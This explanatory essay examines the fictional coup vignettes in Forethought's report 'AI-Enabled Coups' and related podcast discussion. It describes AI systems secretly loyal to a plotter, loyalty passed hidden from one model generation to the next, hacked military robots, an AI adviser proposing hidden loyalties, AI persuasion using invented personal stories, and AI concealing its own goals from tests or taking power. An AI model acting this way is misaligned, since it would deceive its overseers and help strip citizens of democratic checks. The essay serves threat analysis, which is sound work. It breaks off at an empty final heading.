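# Automated-military coup vignettes in Forethought's "AI-Enabled Coups"

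## The report, and why coups have needed soldiers

In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group uses advanced artificial intelligence to seize state power illegitimately. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups* in April 2025 with Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to very capable AI. The report describes how such a coup could happen, even in an established democracy, and what might prevent it. The three writers worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies or government programmes that build the most advanced systems. They make no claim about how many such people would want to seize power, and they think the most likely culprit would start with a much more modest aim. The report includes short fictional scenarios, or vignettes, in numbered boxes, and in several of them machines provide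 the armed force.

"AI-Enabled Coups" considers AI systems that surpass the best human experts at the work a seizure of power requires, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. Such systems were far beyond what existed in 2025, when Davidson and colleagues wrote the paper, but they thought them plausible within five or ten years. To estimate how many copies could run at once, they divide the computing power the largest AI company is projected to have by 2030, about 10²³ operations per second, by estimates for a human brain, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI matches the brain's efficiency, that company could run between a million and ten billion copies.

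The systems must also do physical work. The military scenarios mostly depend on fully autonomous military systems, meaning AI-run robots, drones or vehicles that replace soldiers rather than assist them. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that operating a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour and could cost less than $1 with mass production, though they concede that matching people at every task would require significant technical progress. They do not assume that developers will have learned to make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it. If developers succeed, someone can direct the AI to pursue one person's goals, but even if they fail without noticing, a plotter might still launch a coup and later lose power to the machines that carried it out.

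"AI-Enabled Coups" organises its argument around three risk factors. Singular loyalty is an AI system's open disposition to obey one leader or a small group above the law or the institution. A leader with a workforce of such systems no longer has to earn anyone's allegiance. Secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately built into a system, to serve someone other than those it appears to serve. The head of an AI project is most likely to attempt this, because one compromised generation of systems could build the same loyalty into the next. Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most powerful AI capabilities. These factors reinforce one another. For instance, a president with exclusive access could ask an AI adviser whether the army's machines were loyal enough to make a coup worth risking.

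### Two kinds of coup

In the AXRP podcast episode about the report, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson divides coups into two kinds. In a military coup, members of the armed forces take power by force or the threat of it. Typically, a senior general sends battalions to occupy important buildings, intimidates possible opponents and announces victory over the radio. In a self-coup, which the report calls an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the checks on his power by packing the courts and legislature with loyalists and rewriting the law. This can take years, and observers may disagree about when it became a coup. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most people considered authoritarian by 2020. Military coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and Davidson worries more about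 self-coups there, even without AI.

Both kinds need many other people. A general cannot occupy the ministries alone. A president who wants to rule without limits needs officials to carry out his orders and supporters to back him at each step. He has to offer them a justification they can believe in, which rules out the most brazen moves. Both still need cooperation after the takeover. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave power back because discontent had spread widely among the people it needed to keep the country running. He argues that sufficiently capable AI could replace the people whose cooperation such a government lacks.

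### How a minority can carry an army

The report bases its account of how military coups work on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose *Seizing Power* (2014) combines a database of coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 with close studies of seven attempts in Ghana and one in the Soviet Union. Danny Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) describes the older views Singh argued against, which treated a coup either as a battle won by the stronger or more skilful side, or as a violent election won by the side with more support. Singh regards a coup as a coordination game, which Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* defines as a situation where everyone has reason to do what the others are doing, so each person acts on a guess about what the others will do.

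In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh says that an officer who hears a coup is under way is concerned first with avoiding a civil war, or a fight between soldiers of the same army. The safest course is to join the side that will win, which is the side most other officers join. Ghanaian officers told Singh that their own politics had little to do with their choice.

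Before the coup, everyone expects everyone else to obey the government. This expectation can sustain a government that the whole army dislikes, because a soldier who rebelled alone would expect his colleagues to arrest him, and they would, even if they agreed with him. The plotters have to convince the whole army, at about the same time, that everyone else will side with the coup.

Plotters seize the radio station so that they can tell every officer that the coup has succeeded, and so that each officer knows the others have heard the same thing. Singh thought Juan Guaidó, the Venezuelan opposition leader, got this wrong in 2019 when he announced his uprising on Twitter. In GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó’s “Coup” Failed*, Singh said that a viral tweet reaches perhaps 2 percent of the population over five days. Plotters who appeal for help reveal that they have not won, so competent ones announce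 that the army is already behind them. The announcement is more believable if they have occupied buildings and a general stands beside the speaker. If nobody objects, each officer takes the silence of the others for consent. Davidson describes plotters who gather the senior commanders in a room, tell them that all of them have agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone speaks.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, found it odd that a third of an army could beat the other two thirds. Davidson answered that it could not if the two thirds all knew they were on the same side. But if a tenth of the army storms the key buildings and frightens the commanders into silence, officers cannot safely ask each other which side they support. Most of the army may still prefer the old government, but each officer sees what looks like a finished coup and does nothing.

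Davidson then applies the same arithmetic to machines. A coup could succeed if 10 percent of the military's AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 percent defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. This is a problem for anyone designing a cautious military robot, because in Singh's game standing aside when the law is unclear helps whoever moves first, even though it sounds like the safe choice. Loyal machines would also spare the plotter the hardest part of a coup, which is winning support without knowing who will give it. A rebel general cannot be sure which units will follow him until the coup is nearly over, while a plotter whose robots reliably obey him knows at the start and has only the remaining humans to convince.

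Orbach accepts the core of Singh's theory but thinks it claims too much. Singh's sample leaves out the coups of the interwar years, and seven of the eight case studies come from a single country. In Japan in February 1936, junior officers seized much of central Tokyo and for some hours seemed as if they might win, until Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put them down. Many soldiers regarded the emperor as divine, so ideology and a figure outside the army decided the outcome. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters took over a television station and declared victory on air, much as Singh's theory would recommend. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan responded through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

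These are fair objections to Singh, but they give little reason to worry less about robots. The Japanese rebels' own men deserted them, and the Turkish crowds faced soldiers who had to decide what to do about unarmed people. Neither the emperor nor the crowds could have swayed machines loyal to the plotter.

### Small coups, and orders people refused

Davidson and colleagues give three examples to show how small a winning force can be: 150 soldiers "successfully overthrew" President Léon Mba of Gabon in 1963, 60 deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and 10 carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These examples need some correction.

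The Gabon coup began on 17 February 1964, when army and police rebels seized President Mba and made him announce his resignation on the radio, according to *Gabon Coup Reversed* (1964), a report from the news digest Facts on File. French troops flew in the next day from Senegal and Congo-Brazzaville and took the strategic points of the capital. On 19 February they overran the rebels' camp in five hours, killing at least 18 Gabonese soldiers, and Mba was president again on the 20th. The rebels had done what plotters must do under Singh's theory, and no Gabonese force moved against them. They lost to the French army, whose actions did not depend on what Gabonese officers expected of one another. The 150 rebels were also a sizeable share of the local forces, since Time's *Gabon, West Germany* put the whole army at 400.

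The figure for Ghana is also misleading because the ten men had help before the coup succeeded. The men who drove around the main army base in Accra calling for support met little response at first. Some hours later, word spread that Jerry Rawlings, a popular former leader, was behind them. This changed expectations, and the troops at the base joined the coup and seized the airport, the army headquarters and the radio station.

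Baynham (1986), in *Armed Forces and Intervention in Tropical Africa*, also gives a figure of 60 paratroopers for Dahomey. The 1966 coup in Ghana, which Baynham also covers, may be a better example than any of the three, since 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 brought down Kwame Nkrumah. However, all of these coups involved small armies in young states, so they are weak evidence of how many robots a plotter would need in a country like the United States.

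Baynham also explains that Soglo fell because he had been using army units to break strikes, and Major Kouandété, who disliked the work, turned his units on Soglo instead. So one of the report's examples of a tiny coup is also a case of an officer refusing an order, which is the check that Davidson and colleagues fear losing. The example shows that soldiers' ability to disobey a president can also allow them to remove him.

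The best-known example of refusal in "AI-Enabled Coups" is a civilian one, the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973. President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused, and the next in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The two refusals did not save the prosecutor's job, but they showed the public what Nixon was doing, and he was out of office within ten months. "AI-Enabled Coups" also cites company whistleblowers, soldiers who would not help with coups, and autocrats who have had to keep their armies content. Sometimes the prospect of refusal is enough to stop an attack. Orbach recounts how the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow in 1991 called off their assault on the parliament because they were almost certain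 that their troops would not obey.

### Earlier statements of the idea, and the vignettes

The idea that robot soldiers could remove this check predates the report. Bill Hibbard gave an early version in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Two papers published in the months before the report discuss related risks. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that states have served their people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that AI could gradually end that need without anyone plotting it. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), include the concentration of power among several challenges that very fast AI progress could bring at once. Davidson and colleagues focus on a deliberate act by a particular person, and ask which office that person would hold and what characteristics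 the machines would need.

Their vignettes answer in pieces. None of them follows a head of state from openly loyal robots to a completed coup. The army vignette comes closest, and it stops at the point where the robots would obey an illegal order. A reader has to assemble the rest from the other boxes, the argument around them and Davidson's later interviews. In the order of the boxes, power goes to:

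- **Box 1** (an AI project, an army and a government): nobody yet, though in each case AI systems end up too loyal to a leader.
- **Box 2:** Nathan Reeves, the head of a US government AI project, through military machines secretly loyal to him.
- **Box 3:** a president who hacks the army's robots.
- **Box 4:** a company's chief executive, with drones that his own robots build.
- **Box 5, self-coup:** a head of state with exclusive access to AI and no robot army.
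- **Box 5, military coup:** a group of senior officers who hack the AI adviser on which most of the military relies.

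## The army vignette: robots that obey both the law and the head of state

In the four-sentence military scenario in Box 1, relations with a rival power are getting worse, so military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace human soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and the officials are under immense pressure to deploy quickly. The developers train the system to follow both the law and the head of state, but never make clear which takes priority when the two conflict. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the system will sometimes obey the head of state even when his orders are illegal and could enable a coup.

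The story stops there, with the robots in service and no coup under way. Nobody has yet given an illegal order, and the head of state may not plan to give one. Leaders also want obedient systems for ordinary reasons, such as getting their policies carried out. But this leader or a later one could use the robots' obedience to stage a coup.

The robots must obey both the law and the head of state, with no rule for choosing between them, so they are not singularly loyal. Davidson and colleagues call this kind of fault a flawed command structure, meaning that one person's orders carry too much weight. The developers created the fault by leaving the order of priority open, without ever writing that the head of state outranks the law.

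### Why an army might buy such robots

Armies understand the importance of a sound chain of command, so Davidson and colleagues have to explain why one would accept robots that obey both the law and the head of state. Their first reason is that the head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces, so a demand that the robots obey him sounds like how armies already work. By then, AI may also have helped him remove other checks on his power. On AXRP, Davidson says he is especially worried about countries such as China and Russia, where the leader has already completed half the steps.

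It is also hard to specify what the robots should do. Laws, orders, social norms and morality often conflict, and each is a matter of degree. Someone has to decide how much legal risk a robot should take, and what it should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. Current military AI follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping its actions within the law. When a robot replaces the operator, that check disappears unless the robot will sometimes refuse an order that a commander insists is lawful, and many people would hesitate to give a weapon that much discretion.

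A crisis makes both problems worse. A government that fears losing a war may regard poorly tested robots as the lesser evil. Davidson and colleagues expect millions of AI researchers to speed up weapons development, which would increase the pressure to deploy each new system before a rival does. Officials facing an immediate foreign threat could easily dismiss a warning about coups as speculative.

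The difficulty of specifying correct behaviour is the hardest of these causes to remove, because even a country with an honest leader and no enemies would have to decide what its robots should do when the law is unclear.

### Persuading a robot that an order is legal

Even if the developers did put the law first, the leader could still try to make an illegal order look legal. Davidson and colleagues point out in their footnotes that an AI system may have less context than a human soldier and may be easier to deceive. A soldier sent to arrest "terrorists" in the parliament building has probably followed the news and may recognise the people inside, while a robot may have only the information its commanders have given it.

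The leader could also look for a legal argument that would persuade the robots. Plotters have always offered legal and moral justifications for their coups, but these had to convince people. If developers do not trust AI to follow the spirit of the law, they may train it to follow the letter, and then a loophole that human officers would never take seriously might be enough. AI advisers could suggest loopholes, and with enough computing power the leader could search aggressively for one that worked. The robots might be especially willing to accept his reasoning because they had been trained to obey him.

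This search would be much safer for the leader than recruiting generals, because a general who isn't persuaded may report the plot. If the leader could obtain a copy of the robots' software, he could test thousands of arguments in private without alerting anyone.

Without such tests, perhaps nobody will know beforehand how the system would act in a coup. That uncertainty could deter a cautious leader, since the machines might refuse his orders. But it also means the legislature can't tell whether it is in danger. The leader has the advantage if he can run experiments on the software and his opponents cannot.

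### From obedient robots to unchecked power

Davidson described what might happen next in his AXRP interview, published in August 2025. In this version, the United States is rushing to deploy military AI because of tensions with China. The president says the machines should obey the commander-in-chief, and that nobody has ever expected a drone to check whether an order is legal. Critics object that he could use such an army to stage a coup. But he has many supporters and a record of punishing opponents, so he gets his way. His robots are more dangerous than those in Box 1, which at least have some training to follow the law.

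The president can demand loyalty in public and call it proper, so he doesn't need secret loyalties, which are technically difficult and which someone with a better test might discover years later. He also doesn't need an AI that is brilliant at strategy, because the plan is obvious and he can do what he wants once the robots obey him.

Davidson expects the president to use no more force than he has to, rather than begin by storming buildings, because he benefits if people still see him as legitimate. He ignores one check on his power and then another. When protesters gather, he orders drones to clear them away, probably without shooting many people. Human soldiers might have balked at this, and Davidson mentions the friction between Donald Trump and the military when Trump wanted help deterring protests. The president replaces officials who will not cooperate with AI, and jails some of those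 who openly refuse. By the time everyone can see that he is in charge, he would have carried out a self-coup with the army's backing.

Filan wondered why other people could not use their own AI to stop the president. Davidson answered that the government controls the robots, so nobody else can install different software on them. Filan also saw a legal obstacle to resistance. If the president's control of the robots is arguably lawful, those who resist it may be the ones staging a coup.

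Filan and Davidson discussed whether a robot army with no duty except to obey the president would be lawful, which is disputed. Filan thought a president could make a reasonable case that it would be. The Constitution makes him commander-in-chief, and the prominent unitary executive theory holds that he personally controls the executive branch. Davidson replied that the Constitution's design clearly limits the president's control of the military, and that such an army would violate its spirit. But the drafters did not plan for robot armies, and Davidson was not confident that the text, read line by line, forbids one. Filan added that American judges, especially on the Supreme Court, tend to give more weight to the text than to what its writers intended, which would help the president's case.

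Both think the question is open, so they disagree less than it first appears. That uncertainty may be enough for the president, because the robots could be in service long before a court ruled. A court might also give in. In Box 1's scenario about civilian government, a president pressures the judges into allowing him to replace officials with loyal AI.

### What the other 90,000 robots do

Davidson said on AXRP that a tenth of the machines might be enough for a coup. He was thinking of a secretly loyal tenth, but the arithmetic is the same if the loyalty is open. Suppose an army has 100,000 robots and few human soldiers. The president can count on 10,000 of the robots to obey any order, and the other 90,000 do nothing when it is unclear who holds lawful authority. He sends his 10,000 to surround the legislature, the courts and the main broadcasters. The rest stay at their bases, so he meets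 no armed resistance.

If the developers had instead trained the 90,000 to defend the legislature against anyone who attacks it, the president would have the same number of loyal robots, but they would face a force nine times as large. The coup would fail, or he would never attempt it. The outcome therefore depends less on the number of loyal robots than on what the others do in a disputed crisis.

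If numbers alone decided the fight, the defenders would need just over 10,000 of the 90,000, or one robot in nine. Even that share of human soldiers might not intervene, because in Singh's account each waits to see what the others will do. Robots with the same software would probably reach the same decision, so nearly all or nearly none would intervene. Box 1 appears to describe a single system with a single kind of training, so its choice between obeying the law and obeying the head of state could commit the whole army at once.

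Davidson calls the robot that replaces one soldier "just a simplification". He expects a real force to have hundreds of different AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment, and some might defend the legislature while others stood by.

Davidson and colleagues note that a flawed command structure could let the president stop the military from intervening in a coup even if he could not use it to seize power. An order to remain at base does not obviously break any law. Robots that would refuse to storm a parliament might therefore obey an order to stay away while a small group of human supporters stormed it.

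Training robots to defend the legislature also creates problems. The robots would have to judge who was attacking whom, and a president could claim that the legislature had begun the coup. Davidson gives the example of California declaring independence illegally, with much of the country in favour. An automated army would have to respond. In a human army, a power struggle decides such cases when they arise, but the people who write the robots' training rules could decide them years earlier, perhaps without realising it.

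### Reasons to doubt the scenario

Militaries are careful with new weapons, and Davidson and colleagues accept that this will slow automation. But they argue that competition will push armies to automate anyway, and that a plotter would not need a fully automated army, since small forces have carried out coups before. Much of the military's caution is also directed at hidden loyalties. Davidson takes some hope from the fact that armies already look for spies and would review the designs of systems in which a company might hide such loyalties. Those precautions do little against a president who openly demands obedience, because a robot that follows his orders would pass a test of whether it respects the chain of command.

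Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) raises a more basic doubt about whether such an army could exist. Lindsay argues that AI makes predictions easier to make, but that they are useful only with good data and human judgement about what to aim for. Companies have both because they work within stable institutions, with shared standards and fairly settled goals. Both are harder to get in war, because wars are rare and differ from one another, enemies deceive, and people on the same side disagree about what they are fighting for. Lindsay therefore expects automation to work best in the most bureaucratic parts of an army, such as logistics and personnel, and thinks fully autonomous robot armies "may be simply impossible".

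Lindsay draws on David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising the US missile-defence programme known as "Star Wars". Parnas argued that nobody could test the programme's software under realistic conditions before it was needed in a war. Other military software became reliable because programmers repaired it in the field, even flying by helicopter to navy ships, but a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs.

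In 2023, Lindsay described AI with general human abilities as science fiction, a judgement that has held up poorly. But even if he is right about war, a coup is a different task. The plotter knows the capital's streets and his targets' addresses, and he may face no organised enemy. By Lindsay's own reasoning, machines should do better in such an orderly setting than on a battlefield.

Parnas's point about testing is harder to answer. An army cannot rehearse a real constitutional crisis, so its tests may reveal little about whose orders the robots would follow in one. Lindsay also expects that military AI will still need people to maintain and direct it. If so, technicians could refuse to help a president who attacked the legislature, which would preserve some of the protection that soldiers now provide.

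The leader might also distrust the robots himself. On AXRP, Filan observed that building an army that reliably does what the president wants would be a success for alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people give it. If that research fails, perhaps no sensible president would hand his weapons to AI. Davidson agreed that a president who knew his robots had goals of their own would be unwise to rely on them. But misalignment would protect the legislature only if the president knew about it. Davidson conceded that alignment research could therefore increase the risk of a coup if everyone would otherwise have known that alignment was unsolved.

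Filan made a similar point about the head of an AI company, arguing that someone with a comfortable life should hesitate to attempt a coup if there were even a 5 percent chance that the AI had a hidden agenda. Davidson replied that companies may accept such risks when they release AI for ordinary purposes, but granted that a plotter who had to spread the AI faster than planned would face more risk. His reply is stronger in the army vignette, where the government already trusts robots with weapons because it fears a rival.

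### What robots could do in late 2026

The army in Box 1 was still well beyond what robots could do in late 2026. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The ten tasks came from household and light industrial work. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

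The results were very uneven. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation test, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put only five dishes in the rack, and none ended with any laundry in the washing machine. The same models can also operate physical machines. In a separate test with real robot arms, which the firm describes in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.

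Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best system's relative capability on the company's index rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. Over the same three months, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. It calculates that if the recent pace continued, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year.

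The household tests are only a rough guide to whether robots could do a soldier's job. A robot that can walk to a doorway can do part of a sentry's job, but the simulated tasks did not include handling weapons or dealing with people who fight back. Some steps in Davidson's story may not require a robot that can do everything a soldier does. For example, he imagines the president using drones to clear protesters, and drones do not need the dexterity that household chores require.

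## The vignettes in which one person takes power

A president could replace his officials with loyal AI long before robots could replace soldiers. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that AI makes self-coups more plausible because a leader can gain an advantage in political manoeuvring by keeping the best systems to himself, and needs fewer human supporters if he can replace people with AI.

Davidson used Venezuela to illustrate the manoeuvring. Its leader and his opponents struggled for years, and at one point they locked him up. (Davidson presumably meant Hugo Chávez, whom rebel officers held for two days in 2002.) The leader got out, won re-election and became an autocrat. Davidson thinks that controlling powerful AI, and denying it to the other side, could be a big advantage in such a struggle. His best recent example, in August 2025, was Hungary, where the gradual removal of checks and balances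 had made the country more autocratic. The people who carry out such a leader's policies may balk at, say, extreme surveillance, whereas AI could be far less likely to refuse.

### A president replaces his officials

In Box 1's government vignette, a popular president announces that AI will work throughout the executive branch. He demands that it put his directives first and only minimally check their legality. The press protests and officials resign, but he replaces staff with loyal AI anyway. He pressures the courts into allowing it.

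In Box 1, the president secures obedience through how the AI systems are trained. The judges could have ruled against him, and the developers could have refused to supply AI with so few legal checks. The officials who resign have less effect, because they create vacancies that the president already wants to fill with AI systems. During Watergate, by contrast, officials' refusals forced Nixon to keep looking for someone who would obey.

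Davidson and colleagues don't say how he gets from there to unchecked power, but they argue that loyal AI could help a government surveil people, censor them, spread propaganda and target opponents. Governments also have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. A tax office with unlimited AI inspectors could examine every critic of the president as closely as the law allows. But at the end of the vignette, the legislature is still sitting and nothing has happened to the army.

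### A president wins elections and dissolves the legislature

Box 5 describes a self-coup that succeeds. A head of state moves all development of the most advanced AI into a new government agency, citing national security. He gains exclusive personal access to a huge AI workforce with superhuman skill in political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis. His party wins landslides with carefully targeted messages, while he uses the AI to watch the population and take selected opponents to court. He then launches a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, frames a foreign power for it, and invokes emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature and replaces it with a body of his own.

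The politician has no robot army, so he depends on people who believe him or see no point in resisting. Many people could still refuse. The agency's staff could object to one politician having the whole workforce to himself. Investigators could trace the cyberattack, and judges could throw out his cases. His party's legislators might not want to lose their seats. Above all, soldiers or police would have to keep the legislators out if they tried to return. Davidson and colleagues skip that confrontation by saying there is no meaningful opposition.

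Much depends on how persuasive AI can become. On AXRP, Davidson recalled an experiment on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. AI researched each person and wrote tailored arguments, some with invented emotional stories about its own life. He remembered it scoring at or near the top percentile for persuasiveness. Filan added that the University of Zurich had run the experiment, and that it broke the forum's rules. The result surprised Davidson, but persuading someone who has asked for an argument is much easier than winning a national landslide. He also expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding or mathematics, because developers have no quick automatic way to check whether a political plan is right.

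Davidson was unsure whether exclusive access would be enough for a self-coup. He thought the leader's most obvious move would be to ask his AI how to get loyal systems into the government and the army. In that case, the self-coup in Box 5 would become one of the scenarios in Box 1.

### A president hacks his own army

Box 3 again begins with a government that has centralised AI development on national security grounds. Only a small group of senior officials, including the president, has access to the most advanced hacking capabilities. The army is replacing soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks many military systems at once, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. He then disbands the legislature and declares himself sole leader.

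A commander-in-chief would have little reason to hack robots that already obeyed him. Davidson and colleagues present hacking as a danger even if the army has a sound command structure and its machines have no secret loyalties. Training a robot to defend the legislature won't help if an attacker can take control of the robot.

"AI-Enabled Coups" gives two reasons why one group might be able to break into so many systems. The group could have far better hacking tools than anyone else, and the systems could share the same flaws. If one project's AI designed most of the army's machines in a hurry, it might reuse the same software throughout, so a few flaws would expose most of the force. The AI could also plant such flaws deliberately.

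Other officials with access to the same tools are best placed to stop the president, because they could warn the army or help it defend itself. The vignette doesn't mention what they do. It also ends before the president has to hold on to power while engineers try to shut the robots down and human soldiers decide whether to fight them.

### Two winners from outside the chain of command

Box 2 is set in 2030. The US government combines advanced AI development and computing power in Project Prometheus and puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge. Once he has a system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into weapons, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation builds the loyalty into the next, and no outside tester can find it. Soon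 the army has drones, tanks and communication networks that serve Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Unlike a president, Reeves cannot openly claim the right to command the robots, so he has to hide what he is doing. His researchers could refuse to help, but he replaces them before he needs to ask. After that, hardly anyone knows enough about his plan to refuse to take part.

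The hardest step is passing the AI's hidden loyalty on to the weapons. Reeves's AI would have to design many specialised systems that all ultimately obeyed him, while military contractors reviewed the designs. Davidson told AXRP that a task like this might be impossible. But Davidson and colleagues point out that if one project is far ahead, rival contractors may all have to use its AI to stay competitive. The same hidden loyalty could then reach the army through many suppliers.

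The chief executive in Box 4 takes power without having to get anything past the army. His company's AI automates AI research, then other mental and physical work, and replaces all the employees. The company invents years' worth of technology in months, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, he orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones to "neutralise" key military and government officials. He declares himself acting head of state while thousands of drones patrol the capital.

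By then the company has no employees left to refuse orders or raise the alarm. The government could act earlier, but Davidson and colleagues expect it to be slow. Antitrust cases often take years, American law permits a monopoly that doesn't behave anti-competitively, and a chief executive can hide his holdings in subsidiaries. A head of state could take a similar route by abusing military procurement to build a personal guard.

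On AXRP, Filan asked whether an arms manufacturer had ever used its own fighter planes to stage a coup. Davidson knew of no case. A manufacturer needs soldiers to use its weapons and would have to conspire with other manufacturers. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company could act without conspiring with others.

The drones in Box 4 control only the capital. A general can claim, as Singh's plotters do, that the army already supports him, but a chief executive who has just attacked its commanders would find it much harder to make that claim. The surviving officers would also have an obvious common enemy. They might still give in if the drones were powerful enough, but then the chief executive would have to win by force, which most successful plotters avoid.

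| Vignette | Who gains power | Source of obedience | Who could still refuse | Missing step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1, government | President | AI trained to put his directives first | Judges, developers | From loyal officials to unchecked power |
| Box 3 | President | Hacked robots | Officials with the same tools, remaining soldiers | Keeping control of the robots |
| Box 5, self-coup | Head of state | Persuasion, surveillance, emergency powers | Agency staff, judges, legislators, soldiers | Enforcing the dissolution |
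| Box 2 | Nathan Reeves | Secret loyalty | Researchers, before he replaces them | Getting the loyalty into many different weapons |
| Box 4 | Chief executive | Robots and drones his company owns | Regulators, the army | Control beyond the capital |

### Could opponents use similar AI?

Davidson and colleagues accept that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had equally capable AI, but they expect a gap in capability to open once AI can do AI research. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after that, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates, roughly the difference between GPT-2, which struggled to write coherently, and ChatGPT. In that case, a company four months ahead would have an enormous lead.

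"AI-Enabled Coups" also gives reasons why one developer might not pull far ahead of the others. More than twenty groups have trained models near the frontier since 2020, small developers can often catch up cheaply, and thieves may steal the best models. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had leading public models, though each may have had a stronger unreleased model.

Access to equally capable AI would help opponents most against the election campaign in Box 5 and the hacking in Box 3. It would help less in Box 1, where the president's AI systems hold official positions. Davidson noted on AXRP that an opponent's AI could analyse a decision and recommend a different one, but would have no legal authority to make it.

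In the military coup in Box 5, army personnel can choose among AI advisers from several companies, but most use the same one because it is better than the rest. As a foreign crisis worsens, some senior officers decide that the civilian government is endangering the country. These officers, who include the few with clearance to use the most advanced hacking tools, hack the adviser so that it tells everyone at the same time that the coup has broad support and is already over. Then they occupy key buildings and set up an interim government, and nobody in the army seriously resists.

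The adviser serves the same purpose as Singh's radio station, but an officer who consults it in private has to guess what it has told his colleagues. He could also consult a competing system, and if enough officers did so, the plot might fail.

### Does a self-coup need an army?

The law professor Rosa Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, argues that the US military is no longer the only, or even the main, coercive threat to American democracy. Cyberattacks, disinformation and control of communications can also coerce people on a large scale. Her most detailed example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led at the start of Donald Trump's second term. A small team of computer experts took control of payroll, personnel and data systems at almost every federal agency. Within weeks, it had used AI tools to help put thousands of employees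 on leave and freeze or cancel billions of dollars in spending. Senior officials lost access to their buildings and computers overnight. Brooks writes that many who had resisted Trump in his first term quickly complied, "all without a shot fired".

This makes the government vignette in Box 1 more credible, since DOGE needed neither robots nor especially advanced AI. But DOGE's methods depended on the president's existing authority, and lawsuits were still pending when Brooks wrote. Cutting off a legislator's salary would not remove her from the chamber. If legislators or judges refused to leave, the president would need someone to remove them, and that person could refuse too. A leader may therefore be able to carry out most of a self-coup without an army but still need one to complete it.

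A president might also be able to make human soldiers more compliant. Brooks describes how Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other senior officers in 2025 and replaced them with people he considered more loyal. Four years earlier, the Joint Chiefs had condemned the attack on the Capitol as an assault on the constitutional process. Dismissals can weaken that kind of independence, although a president can't be sure how the replacements will act until he gives the order.

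### What if the AI keeps the power?

A plotter who relies on AI has to trust it when it could most easily take power for itself. He can't ask many people to supervise it, because most of them would oppose his plan. If the AI has hidden goals, it might leave him in office for a while because a human leader would be useful for dealing with other countries.

This matters for an argument that a human coup might be a lesser evil than an AI takeover. Suppose a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. Someone who thought the risk of an AI takeover was above 10 percent might then welcome a coup that ended the reckless race between AI developers. But the coup could itself cause an AI takeover. If the machines did hand power to the plotter, that would suggest they were fairly well aligned, in which case the coup would have averted less danger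 than it seemed to.

Reeves could reduce the risk that his AI was hiding goals of its own by keeping his best tests private and using them to check that it was loyal to him, but only if the tests were as good as he believed. Davidson expects it to become possible to build in secret loyalties before AI can hide its own goals. A large research effort could teach a system to pass outside inspections, while a system with its own agenda would have to work out alone how to fool tests it had never seen.

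Fear of coups is also politically dangerous, because a measure meant to prevent a coup could be the first step towards one. A president who thinks a company's chief executive might seize power has a reason to put his own allies in charge of AI development, and fear of a foreign dictator could lead him to speed it up. Boxes 2 and 3 and the self-coup in Box 5 all begin with a government centralising AI. Davidson thinks a carefully designed central project could be safer than leaving companies almost unchecked, but he would prefer several regulated projects.

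### Claude Mythos and the hacking route

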